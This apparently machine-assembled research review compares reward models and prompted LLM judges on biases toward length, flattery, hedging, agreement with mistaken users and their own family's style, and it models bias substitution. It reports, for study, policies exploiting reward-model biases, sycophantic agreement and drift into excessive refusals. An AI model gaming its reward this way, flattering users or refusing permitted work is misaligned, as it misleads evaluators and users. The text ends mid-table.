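Reward models and prompted judges do disagree, most clearly about flattery rather than length. Two studies gave both kinds of model the same pairs of answers. Models of the same kind differed far more in length bias than the two kinds did on average. Neither study can show what preference training does to a model's biases, because the reward models and judges were mostly built on different language models.

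### Reward models, judges and people on the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual pairs that differed in length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, and three prompted judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each reward model scored the two answers separately. Each judge compared them together and chose the better one or declared a tie. The prompt gave no further criteria, and the judge stated its choice before justifying it.

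The researchers tested length, structure and jargon with 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. They tested flattery with questions they generated that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" They tested vagueness with research questions about language processing, which call for specific answers. GPT-4o wrote all the answers and made the pairs with Reber and colleagues' method of rewriting twice.

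Three people voted on each pair, and 85 to 98 pairs per feature had a clear majority. The table shows how often people and the reward models chose the version with more of the feature, and how often the reward models disagreed with the human majority. The paper reports most of the judges' results in a chart and in words, so the last column is less exact.

| Feature | People chose it | Reward models chose it | Reward models disagreed with people | Prompted judges |
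|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 26–44% | Among their highest disagreement with people |
| List structure | about 89.5% | 89.5% | 12.6% | Less disagreement than on length |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% | Less disagreement than on length |
| Flattery | about 50% | slightly less often than people | 40.6% | Chose it in about 75–85% of pairs |
| Vagueness | far less often than the models | about 61% | over 50% | Among their highest disagreement with people |

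The range for length follows from the other figures. The reward models must have disagreed with people on at least 60.1 − 33.7 = 26.4% of pairs. Their disagreement averaged 39.4% over all five features, so it was at most about 44% on length.

Both kinds of evaluator favoured the longer and vaguer versions more than people did. They differed on flattery, which the judges strongly favoured and the reward models didn't. One possible reason is that the Skywork data include OffsetBias, a dataset in which the rejected answer looks attractive but contains a serious error. Reward models trained on such pairs may learn not to reward a pleasing tone. Alternatively, the judges' training as chatbots may have led them to favour agreeable answers. The study tested neither explanation.

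The rewriting may also have changed more than the intended feature. In the paper's example pair for vagueness, the specific answer is in prose and the vague one is a series of labelled points. The reward models chose the list version in 89.5% of the structure pairs, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for lists.

The human votes are a weak standard for two of the features. Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. If u is the share of unanimous votes, then

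$$\text{agreement} = u + \tfrac{2}{3}(1-u)$$

Agreement was 71.9% for length, which means only about 16% of the votes were unanimous, and 74.1% for flattery. Three people choosing between two answers at random would average 75%, or a little less if some voted for a tie. For these two features, the majority choice on any single pair is therefore close to random, and even a good evaluator would often disagree with it.

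The overall rates are more trustworthy, because random votes would average out near 50%. People chose the longer version in 33.7% of 89 pairs, which is too few to be chance. They had no overall preference on flattery, so the judges' rate of 75% to 85% can't be an exaggeration of a human preference in these pairs. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the three people who voted on those pairs also wrote the study and knew what it was testing.

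### When one answer is clearly better

Each of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs contains two versions of one answer, so even a slight preference can decide the verdict. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, tests whether a feature can outweigh a real difference in quality. For the length test, Gemini 2.0 Flash shortened the answer that people had labelled better and lengthened the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro then removed pairs in which the better answer no longer seemed better, which left 291. Two annotators checked 16 of these and found that the original ranking still held in all of them.

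The benchmark covers 12 biases, but only nine apply to reward models. The other three depend on the order of the answers or on text placed around them, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer. Each result below is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong. The table gives simple averages and ranges for length, flattery and the three features with the largest gaps between the seven prompted judges and the seven reward models.

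| Feature | Prompted judges, average | Range | Reward models, average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 31.5% | 11.2–66.0% | 24.6% | 12.5–38.2% |
| Attractive formatting | 24.5% | 12.2–42.2% | 36.2% | 20.4–50.2% |
| Statement of race | 21.3% | 12.7–29.5% | 31.5% | 18.0–55.0% |
| Statement of gender | 15.9% | 8.9–22.0% | 25.9% | 15.2–35.2% |
| Flattery | 19.7% | 8.1–39.7% | 16.2% | 10.5–20.5% |

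The average rates at which length misled the two types of evaluator differ by 7 percentage points, but individual rates span 55 points among the prompted judges and 26 among the reward models. Length misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, most often. Without GPT-3.5 Turbo, the judges' average falls to 25.8%, almost the same as the reward models' average. Whether an evaluator is a reward model or a prompted judge is therefore a poor predictor of how easily length will mislead it.

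Four generative reward models did worse on length than either group, averaging 52.0% and ranging from 23.9% for Selene-1-Mini to 73.8% for Auto-J. Training a model to write verdicts evidently doesn't make it resistant to length bias.

The reward models did worse than the prompted judges on formatting, race and gender. To test for race and gender bias, the researchers added a sentence such as "I am black." to the start of the better answer. A lower score may reflect prejudice, but an evaluator could also mark the answer down just because that is an odd way for a chatbot to begin.

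Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the three judges that strongly favoured flattery in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test. Yet on JudgeBiasBench, where the answers differed in quality, flattery overturned only 8.1% of its correct verdicts, a smaller share than for any of the seven reward models. These results could both hold if Claude uses an agreeable tone to choose between similar answers but seldom lets it outweigh a real difference in quality. Such a judge could still distort a comparison between two good chatbots, whose answers are often about equally good.

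Another benchmark, RM-Bench, tests whether an evaluator can recognise the better content despite misleading style. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for three prompted judges, with accuracies of 61.0% to 72.5%, and four reward models, with accuracies of 52.5% to 67.7%. The ranges overlap here too, though all of these models are from 2024 or earlier.

### Why reward models favour length in one test and penalise it in another

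The reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs. In the maths test described earlier, Fein and colleagues found that four newer reward models became less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. The difference between these results could come from the training data or from the tests.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used models trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork data, which has about 80,000 pairs, while the Skywork models in the maths test appear to belong to the later V2 series, which was trained on a larger and more carefully filtered dataset. JudgeBiasBench includes a model from each generation, both built on Llama-3.1-8B. Length overturned 22.2% of the older model's correct verdicts and 15.5% of the newer one's. This suggests that the change in training data matters, but with about 240 verdicts per model the difference could still be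 chance.

The tests differ at least as much. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared short and long versions of an answer to an everyday question, where a longer answer can be more complete. Fein and colleagues used heavily padded solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems. A reward model could reasonably give the more complete answer a high score in the first test and the padded one a low score in the second.

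One family of reward models behaves this way. JudgeBiasBench includes three 8-billion-parameter models that Malik and colleagues trained for *RewardBench 2*. These models lost between 30.8% and 38.2% of their correct verdicts when the better answer became shorter and the worse one longer, so they seem to favour length on general questions. Yet AllenAI-Llama-8B, from the same family, had the largest penalty on verbose solutions in the maths test. When Fein and colleagues removed its length direction, its scores changed by less than 10% for shorter answers but by up to 20% for long ones, so the penalty may matter mainly when an answer is very long.

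JudgeBiasBench can't directly show a length penalty, because the worse answer in its length test is always the longer one. A model that penalises length will pick the better answer simply because it is shorter.

### The same language model with and without preference training

Neither study holds the underlying language model or its size constant across the two kinds of evaluator. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared open reward models with commercial judges of undisclosed size. All seven reward models in JudgeBiasBench have about 8 billion parameters, while its prompted judges range from 7 billion parameters to some of the largest models of 2025. The evaluators also differ in whether they see one answer or two and whether they can reason before deciding.

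How prompted judges compare with reward models depends on the judges' size. The two prompted judges closest in size to the reward models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lost 41.2% and 36.2% of their correct verdicts to length, more than six of the seven reward models did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi-K2 lost an average of 19.3%, less than most of the reward models. Large prompted judges may therefore resist length bias because they are better at judging quality, rather than because they avoided preference training.

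JudgeBiasBench also allows a close comparison between prompted Qwen3-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model that, judging by its name, was built on Qwen3-8B. Length bias turned 12.5% of the reward model's correct verdicts into wrong ones, compared with 41.2% for the prompted judge. The rates were 10.5% and 26.9% for flattery, but nearly equal for formatting, at 22.2% and 22.4%. The weighted average over the nine shared biases was 11.4% for the reward model and about 21% for the prompted judge.

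A second comparison between a reward model and a prompted judge built on the same model gave the opposite result. Zhou and colleagues trained a reward model from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a general preference dataset, replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with one that pushes the better answer's score at least 1 point above the worse one's. The reward model lost 33.3% of its correct verdicts over the nine biases, while the prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost about 25%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the prompted judge lost 31.6% and the trained reward model lost 31.2%, although the judge's figure covers all 12 biases.

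Preference training therefore seems able to strengthen or weaken a model's biases, probably depending on the data. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, adding training pairs in which the worse answer had the biased feature cut the rate from 33.3% to 14.4%, with the same language model and loss. Some of that improvement may be overcorrection. The new reward model's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 77.7% when the features were added, which suggests that it had learned to penalize some of them.

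These matched comparisons still change several things at once. Turning Qwen3-8B into a reward model meant training it on new data, replacing its written verdict with a number, and having it score one answer at a time. Any of these changes could have affected how it responds to length.

### An experiment that would isolate preference training

A controlled comparison would start from one language model that has learned to follow instructions but has had no preference training. That rules out most ordinary chat models. The researchers would then make three evaluators from it:

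| Evaluator | Training on the preference data | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | None | Written verdict |
| Generative reward model | Yes | Written verdict |
| Reward model | Yes | Number |

Comparing the prompted judge with the generative reward model would show the effect of preference training, since both write their verdicts. Comparing the two trained models would show the effect of replacing a written verdict with a number. For this second comparison to be fair, both models should receive the answers the same way, either one at a time or in pairs. An ordinary reward model that scores single answers could be a fourth evaluator.

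The experiment should also use equally sized versions of the preference data in which the longer answer wins 40%, 50% or 60% of pairs. The link between length and quality would need to be the same in each version, because balancing the labels could otherwise create a penalty on length. If preference labels cause length bias, the trained models should favour length more as the longer answer's share of wins rises, while the prompted judge's preference stays the same.

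All the evaluators would then judge the same three sets of pairs: one with equally good answers, one with the better answer padded, and one with the worse answer padded. With 500 pairs in each set, the margin of error on a skew rate near 50% is about 4.4 percentage points, less than half that in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study. Repeating the experiment with several language models and sizes would show whether the result generalizes.

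Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, ran the before-and-after part of this experiment for statements of identity instead of length. They gave language models two copies of the same answer, one starting with "I am a woman." and the other with "I am a man." or no added statement. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to "1" and "2" as the better answer. They then trained these models as reward models on Reddit preferences and repeated the test. The reward models received both answers in nearly the same format as before, so the test itself changed less than it would have with an ordinary reward model.

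Before training, the models had different preferences. For example, Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", and Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training, they all tended to favour "I am a woman." and "I am black." A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice preferred the copy with "I am a woman." to the copy with no such statement in 98.8% of cases.

The direction depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Anthropic's dialogues, whose answers came from a language model, generally preferred answers with no statement of gender. This is fairly strong evidence that preference data can override the original model's biases. It also supports the simpler explanation for some of the race and gender results on JudgeBiasBench, which is that reward models trained on chatbot answers score such statements lower because they are unusual in those answers.

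The base model can still influence a reward model's scores after training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares the scores that reward models built on Gemma and Llama give to single words. During training, the Gemma model's scores rose for words about personal agency, such as "choice", while the Llama model's rose for words about social ties, such as "families". More preference data reduced some of these differences, but a clear gap remained in one pair of models after more than 630,000 preferences. Both models in that pair kept their original output layer and were trained in a way designed to preserve their ability to write text, which may have helped the gap persist.

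Preference data may override a bias about length more easily than a bias about words like "families", because far more labels carry information about length. Researchers could test this conjecture by training reward models from Gemma and Llama on the same pairs and comparing their length biases.

The other half of the experiment, comparing a written verdict with a numerical score, has come closer to examining length. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained two models from Qwen2-7B-Instruct on the same maths preference data: a reward model that gives a score and a generative reward model that writes a judgment. To train the generative model, they had it write several judgments of each pair of answers and taught it to favour those that reached the labelled verdict.

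They then added a length bias to the training data. In a chosen share of the training pairs, GPT-4o restated the correct answer at its end, so padding became a sign of a correct answer. In the hardest test, they padded the wrong answers instead. The generative model remained more accurate than the reward model. Its written reasoning contributed to this, because a version that gave only a verdict did significantly worse once more than a third of the training pairs were padded. On ordinary test pairs, the reasoning made little difference.

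Ye and colleagues suggest that the generative model kept more of what it had learned before preference training because it used its original output layer, while the reward model had to learn a new one. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output layer, since the two models also had different training losses. They didn't include the untrained model in the padding test, so the experiment doesn't measure how much bias preference training added.

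In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the RewardBench pairs in ways that should not affect which answer is better, then tested seven reward models and three generative ones on them. Both kinds became substantially less accurate, so writing out a verdict does not guarantee robustness. In the maths pairs, the correct answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under an "Answer" heading. Swapping these formats could lower a model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

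None of the studies covered here runs the full experiment for length, or even makes the simpler comparison between reward models and the newest judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges from 2026 and eight typed decision models on a broad set of biases, but left out reward models. Scoring their padded pairs with the current Skywork reward models would be an easy first step.

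## Which content biases remain in a reward model that ignores length?

A reward model that ignores length can still penalise hedging, reward agreement with a mistaken user and favour the style of particular language models. A policy trained on a length-corrected score may exploit these other biases more than it would without the correction, an effect Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution.

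The table combines three results for the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. The first is the within-prompt correlation between score and length, from the earlier test on unpadded maths solutions. The next two subsections explain the other two.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Chose the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
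| DeBERTa (older) | 0.297 | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030 | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022 | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

Length barely affects how the four newer models score these solutions, although they penalise heavily padded ones. Hedging lowers the accuracy of all four more than it lowers DeBERTa's, and DeBERTa is the only model that clearly favours long solutions.

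### Hedged answers

Fein and colleagues took questions with checkable answers from four benchmarks covering maths, reasoning and general knowledge. They wrote each answer in a direct form and in a hedged form, which began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a reward model capable of answering the questions should score the versions in this order:

$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

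A hedge makes a correct answer slightly less useful, but it makes a wrong answer less misleading.

All five models departed from this order. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong answer was direct, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the maths questions, each of the four newer models usually preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged correct one, and Skywork-Llama-8B chose the hedged correct answer in 26.5% of pairs. When both versions gave the same wrong maths answer, these four models preferred the hedged version less than 6% of the time.

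Length probably doesn't explain the penalty for hedging, because the hedge adds only a few words and a preference for long answers would have favoured the hedged version. DeBERTa was already close to chance on the maths questions and had little accuracy to lose, so its small loss doesn't show that it doesn't penalise hedging. The penalty may come from labellers who prefer confident answers when they can't check the facts, but the study didn't investigate the cause.

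### Agreement with a mistaken user

To test agreement, the researchers added a user's suggested answer to the question, such as "I think the answer is 12." They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct option highest without a suggestion. Its accuracy without suggestions was therefore 100%, and a wrong suggestion was no good reason for its scores to change.

The models still chose the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. AllenAI-Llama-8B is the clearest example, since it agreed with 99.6% of correct suggestions and 58.3% of wrong ones. DeBERTa agreed with 63.3% of wrong suggestions, but this figure is harder to interpret because the model agreed with only 60.2% of correct ones. It often dropped the right answer even when the user had confirmed it, so some of its changes probably came from the altered prompt rather than a bias toward agreeing with the user.

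The competing answers had the same form and differed only in the option they named, so length can hardly explain these results. Agreement with the user also differs from flattery, which prompted judges favoured much more than reward models did in the earlier comparison. A reward model may give no extra reward for praise and still give too much weight to a user's opinion about a fact.

### Why a linear correction works for hedging but not for agreement

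Fein and colleagues tried to remove both biases by projecting out a direction, as they had done for length. For hedging, they used the average difference between the hidden states of hedged and direct answers. This reduced the accuracy loss from 9.4–30.6 points to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models still preferred direct answers on questions they had got right, and usually preferred hedged answers on questions they had got wrong.

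The same method failed to correct the bias towards agreement. On one benchmark, it lowered the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had originally got wrong, it also lowered the rate at which the model accepted correct suggestions, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths questions, it made AllenAI-Llama-8B follow wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and accept correct ones less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

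The correction changes two answers' scores by the same amount if they lie equally far along the removed direction, which helps explain the difference. This suits hedging because the hedged and direct versions give the same answer, so the direction between them contains the wording of the hedge and little about correctness. Removing this direction takes away roughly the same unwanted penalty from every hedged answer.

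An answer that agrees with the user is correct only when the user is right. If correct and incorrect agreeing answers lie equally far along the direction, the correction lowers their scores equally, although only the incorrect ones should be penalized. A good correction would have to depend on whether the user is right, which the reward model can't always determine. When it can't, the user's suggestion can be useful evidence.

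The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the hidden states, as they had for length. These separated hedged from direct answers with scores of 0.81 to 1.00 (0.5 is guessing), which fell to between 0.52 and 0.56 after the researchers removed one direction. The classifiers were much worse at separating agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one, scoring 0.49 to 0.77. This fits the explanation, but the second task is harder because it requires knowing which answers are correct. A fairer comparison would test how well a classifier separates agreement from disagreement.

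A linear correction can also remove useful information about confidence. In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether that model could answer the question. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing them at half strength left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35. So the strength of a correction has to be tuned separately for each model.

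### The style of particular language models

Reward models may also favour text that a particular language model would be likely to write. To measure this, Fein and colleagues had ten language models calculate the probability of the same answers. For a language model m, they divided the log-probability of answer y by its size in bytes, so that long answers didn't look improbable merely because they were long:

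$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

Every model gives plain, predictable text a high value. Subtracting the median of the other nine models' values from model m's value therefore leaves a measure of how typical the answer is of model m in particular. This measure was then correlated with each reward model's scores on 4,800 answers to real users' prompts.

The average size of the correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12, so most styles mattered little. But all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. A correlation of 0.37 corresponds to about 14% of the variation in the ranking of scores.

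This test doesn't hold quality fixed, so answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may have been better. Quality is harder to use as an explanation for the Llama-2-7B results, because Llama-2-7B's style correlated at −0.21 with Skywork-Llama-8B's scores and at +0.16 with DeBERTa's. If the style were just a sign of quality, the correlation should have the same sign for all good reward models.

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, looked for the same problem by comparing reward models with human votes. They had five reward models score chatbots' answers to the AlpacaEval questions and compared the results with the chatbots' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena. Elo is a rating system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives an expected win rate P. If the reward model's scores imply a win rate of P̂ instead, the mismatch is

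$$\frac{|\hat{P} - P|}{\max(P,\,1-P)}$$

The scores broadly followed the ratings, but the reward models overvalued some chatbots. The largest mismatches were for Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preferences, when compared with GPT-4o-mini. They ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across the five reward models. Since the denominator is at least 0.5, a mismatch of 0.64 means the win rate was at least 32 percentage points too high.

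Length doesn't seem to explain the mismatch. In 20,000 pairs of answers from these two chatbots, the ones that an older Skywork reward model preferred were only 5% longer than the ones it rejected, but they contained 2.4 times as many emojis and 25% more bold text. Emojis were too rare to explain much of the mismatch, so the researchers suspect that many subtler patterns contributed. They found that the overvalued chatbots had generally gone through preference training. Such training may teach a chatbot the patterns that reward models overvalue, but the study didn't test this.

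The correction subtracts a constant from every score for the overvalued chatbot so that its average win rate matches the Elo prediction. Fine-tuning the Skywork reward model on pairs relabelled with the adjusted scores raised its accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to misleading style, from 69.9% to 71.5%.

A reward model trained on the relabelled pairs could learn a new bias against emojis and bold text, even in good answers. The preferred answers in these pairs had only 0.61 times as many emojis as the rejected ones and 0.87 times as much bold text, while the length ratio stayed at 1.06. Arena ratings are also an imperfect standard because voters have their own style preferences.

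### Preferences inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* removes almost all variation in length by scoring one-word answers. It tests ten leading reward models on 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored a form of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored a form of "Freedom" highest.

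The difference extended to other words. On average, the ten words that the Gemma-based reward models scored highest included five about relationships and none about personal achievement or freedom. For the Llama-based reward models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The original Gemma and Llama models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before they were trained to follow instructions.

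In the researchers' own training runs, the gap between Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models largely closed at about 100,000 preference pairs, but Qwen-based models still differed from both. These questions have no correct answer, so neither preference is a mistake. But either could bias an evaluation of essays or life advice in a way the developer did not choose. It is still uncertain how strongly these preferences affect full-length answers.

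### Why judges prefer their own family's answers

Prompted judges also favour particular models' text, most obviously their own. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. The average difference was 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures compare ranks for the same answer, so a judge doesn't look biased merely because it writes good answers.

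A judge can favor its own answers even when it gives them a low win rate. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of its competitors, but the other judges ranked its answers even lower. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower rubric scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. Without the rubric, the average self-preference was still 1.26 places.

The preference seems to extend to related models. The study included two models from each company, and judges ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. If a judge favoured only its own answers, averaging its ranks with those of the other model in its family should have roughly halved the effect. It didn't, which suggests that judges favour the other model's answers almost as much as their own. The researchers caution that two models per family are too few to settle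 the question.

An LLM judge may favour text that resembles its own writing. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges gave more predictable text higher ratings than people did. A reward model doesn't write answers, but it might similarly favour the style of its base model. The style correlations only partly support this. Skywork-Qwen-8B's scores had a correlation of 0.06 with the style of its base model, Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.24 for Qwen2.5-7B. For the two reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's style had the second-highest correlation with their scores.

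The preference data are a more likely source, because reward models learn whatever distinguishes winning answers from losing ones. Fein and colleagues note that text from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families is common in open preference datasets. Researchers could test this explanation by training the same base model twice, once on labels in which Qwen's answers usually win and once on labels in which they win half the time.

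The two causes need different precautions. Adding judges from other families should dilute a judge's preference for its own family, but adding more reward models may help much less if they all learned from the same preference data.

### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Bias substitution starts with correlated cues. For example, confident answers contain fewer hedges, so they tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar link between agreement and length in 14,375 chatbot answers to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the chatbot and the post.

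Suppose a reward model adds up length L, confidence C and true quality Q, with a weight of 1 on each:

$$r = L + C + Q$$

A policy trains on this reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting point. If the three features follow a joint normal distribution in the starting policy's answers, training changes average confidence by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(C,L) + \mathrm{Var}(C) + \mathrm{Cov}(C,Q)}{\beta}$$

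If β = 1, confidence has a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5 with length, and confidence is unrelated to quality, then average confidence rises by 0.5. If a developer removes length from the reward, the Cov(C, L) term disappears and average confidence rises by 1.0 instead.

The correction left the weight on confidence at 1. Confidence rises twice as much after the correction because hedges no longer earn a reward for adding length. If the developer goes further and gives length a weight of −1, confidence rises by 1.5, since dropping hedges then raises the score by making the response both more confident and shorter.

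This change appears only in the answers that the policy writes after training, so a test on a fixed set of answers would miss it. The test would correctly show that the reward no longer depends on length and that it depends on confidence as much as before.

### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model whose accuracy fell 27.1 points on hedged answers. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to a prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They subtracted λ points from each answer's score for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each version four times.

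They then tested the policies on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, where the policy had to produce its own answer and state the probability that the answer was correct.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
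| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 = guessing) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. At λ = 8, it also made the policy significantly more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, without affecting MMLU. Training without the penalty (λ = 0) left TriviaQA accuracy and stated confidence almost unchanged from the untrained policy's 56% and 81%, so the damage came from the length penalty rather than from training on the reward model alone.

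The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, mostly because accuracy fell. Confidence rose by only 4 points. The researchers call this bias substitution because confidence rose at all; otherwise, they would have counted the same loss of accuracy as overcorrection. They didn't check whether the reward model scored the more confident answers higher during training, so the proposed mechanism is plausible but unproven.

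The result also comes from a single policy, reward model and training dataset. With four runs, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%. The penalty was a fixed amount per token rather than an estimate of the reward model's length bias, so a correction that matched that bias more closely might do less harm.

Two other studies, which Lamparth and colleagues summarise, suggest that biases other than confidence can remain when length is controlled. Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote answers without changing their length and scored them with the same Skywork model. It rewarded 10 of 17 tested features that a strong prompted judge marked down, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations. Miao and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a length penalty and a different reward model, and the policies drifted towards excessive refusals.

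### Why a fixed test set can't tell a removed bias from a relocated one

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that moved it elsewhere. This holds even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. Adding test questions or measuring more features doesn't help, as long as the answers stay fixed.

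The proof changes only the policy that will train on the reward, and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same. In the example above, removing length changes average confidence by −Cov(L, C)/β and average quality by −Cov(L, Q)/β. Both covariances are taken over the starting policy's answers, which the test set doesn't contain. The table follows the four cases in the proof, with β = 1 and the sign of one covariance reversed to match the example.

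| Cov(L, C) | Cov(L, Q) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but also more confident ones |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every possible score on the test set is the same in all four cases. So a reward model that passes a length test could still improve one developer's policy and make another's worse.

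Despite the theorem, a fixed test can still find a bias in the reward model, and its results may predict what happens in training reasonably well in practice. If the test answers come from the starting policy, a developer can also estimate the outcome of training by giving more weight to answers that the corrected reward favours. This estimate becomes unreliable when training leads the policy to write answers it almost never wrote before.

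According to a second theorem, a developer can separate all four cases by training one policy on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, then comparing their answers on true quality and on every irrelevant feature of concern. This works only for the features measured. A developer who measures length, confidence and agreement could still miss an increase in invented quotations.

### What follows for an evaluator that trains nothing

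An evaluator that only scores finished answers can't cause bias substitution through training, because no policy is changing in response to its scores. If the developer tests the evaluator on a representative sample of the answers it will score, the test answers will also resemble the ones it scores later. Its biases involving hedging, agreement and style are then ordinary measurement errors that a test can find.

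Removing length from a reward model gives its remaining biases a larger share of the variance in its scores. Suppose quality, length and style independently contribute 4, 4 and 2 units of variance. Without length, quality's share rises from 40% to 67%, so the ranking improves. But style's share also rises, from 20% to 33%, and style now causes all the remaining ranking mistakes.

Selecting answers by an evaluator's scores can have some of the same effect as training on those scores. An evaluator that picks the best of 64 answers tends to pick one it overrates, and the effect generally grows with the number of candidates. The same can happen when developers try many versions of a chatbot and keep the one with the highest score.

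The answers may also come from chatbots trained on a similar reward. Zhu and colleagues' reward models overvalued Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, which had already gone through preference training, even though they had only scored its finished answers. An evaluator that works well on one group of chatbots therefore needs a new test when the comparison includes chatbots with a different kind of training.

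## When is a reward model a good evaluator of open-ended answers?

A reward model can be a good evaluator of open-ended answers if it was trained on the judgments of people who share the intended readers' taste, and if nobody has used it to train or select the systems it compares. Being free of length bias is not enough, because random scores are also unaffected by length.

### Bias and accuracy affect a ranking differently

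Suppose people prefer system A to system B on 60% of prompts, and B writes longer answers. The table compares two hypothetical evaluators that agree with people about equally often.

| | Agrees with people when A is better | Agrees with people when B is better | Overall agreement | Picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length bias | 65% | 65% | 65% | 53% |
| Favours long answers | 55% | 75% | 63% | 43% |

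The evaluator without a length bias makes many mistakes, but equally often against both systems, so A still comes out ahead. The mistakes shrink A's lead from 20 points to 6, and it takes roughly 1,100 prompts to distinguish a lead that small from a tie. The evaluator with a length bias is almost as accurate but ranks A below the other system, and adding prompts would only make that wrong result look more certain.

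Gehrmann points out that evaluators that rank whole systems well don't always rank individual answers well, so an evaluator should be tested for its intended use. A leaderboard mainly needs an evaluator whose errors don't favour any system, while best-of-n needs one that is accurate on individual answers.

### How well do they match human preferences?

Three benchmarks compare reward models and LLM judges with people's opinions of open-ended writing. *LitBench* uses stories and votes from Reddit. WritingPreferenceBench, from *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026), uses texts by language models, from poems to product reviews. Infinity-Chat, from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), uses answers to questions that real users asked a chatbot.

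| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench | Infinity-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human standard | Upvotes | Scores from three trained annotators | Average of 25 ratings |
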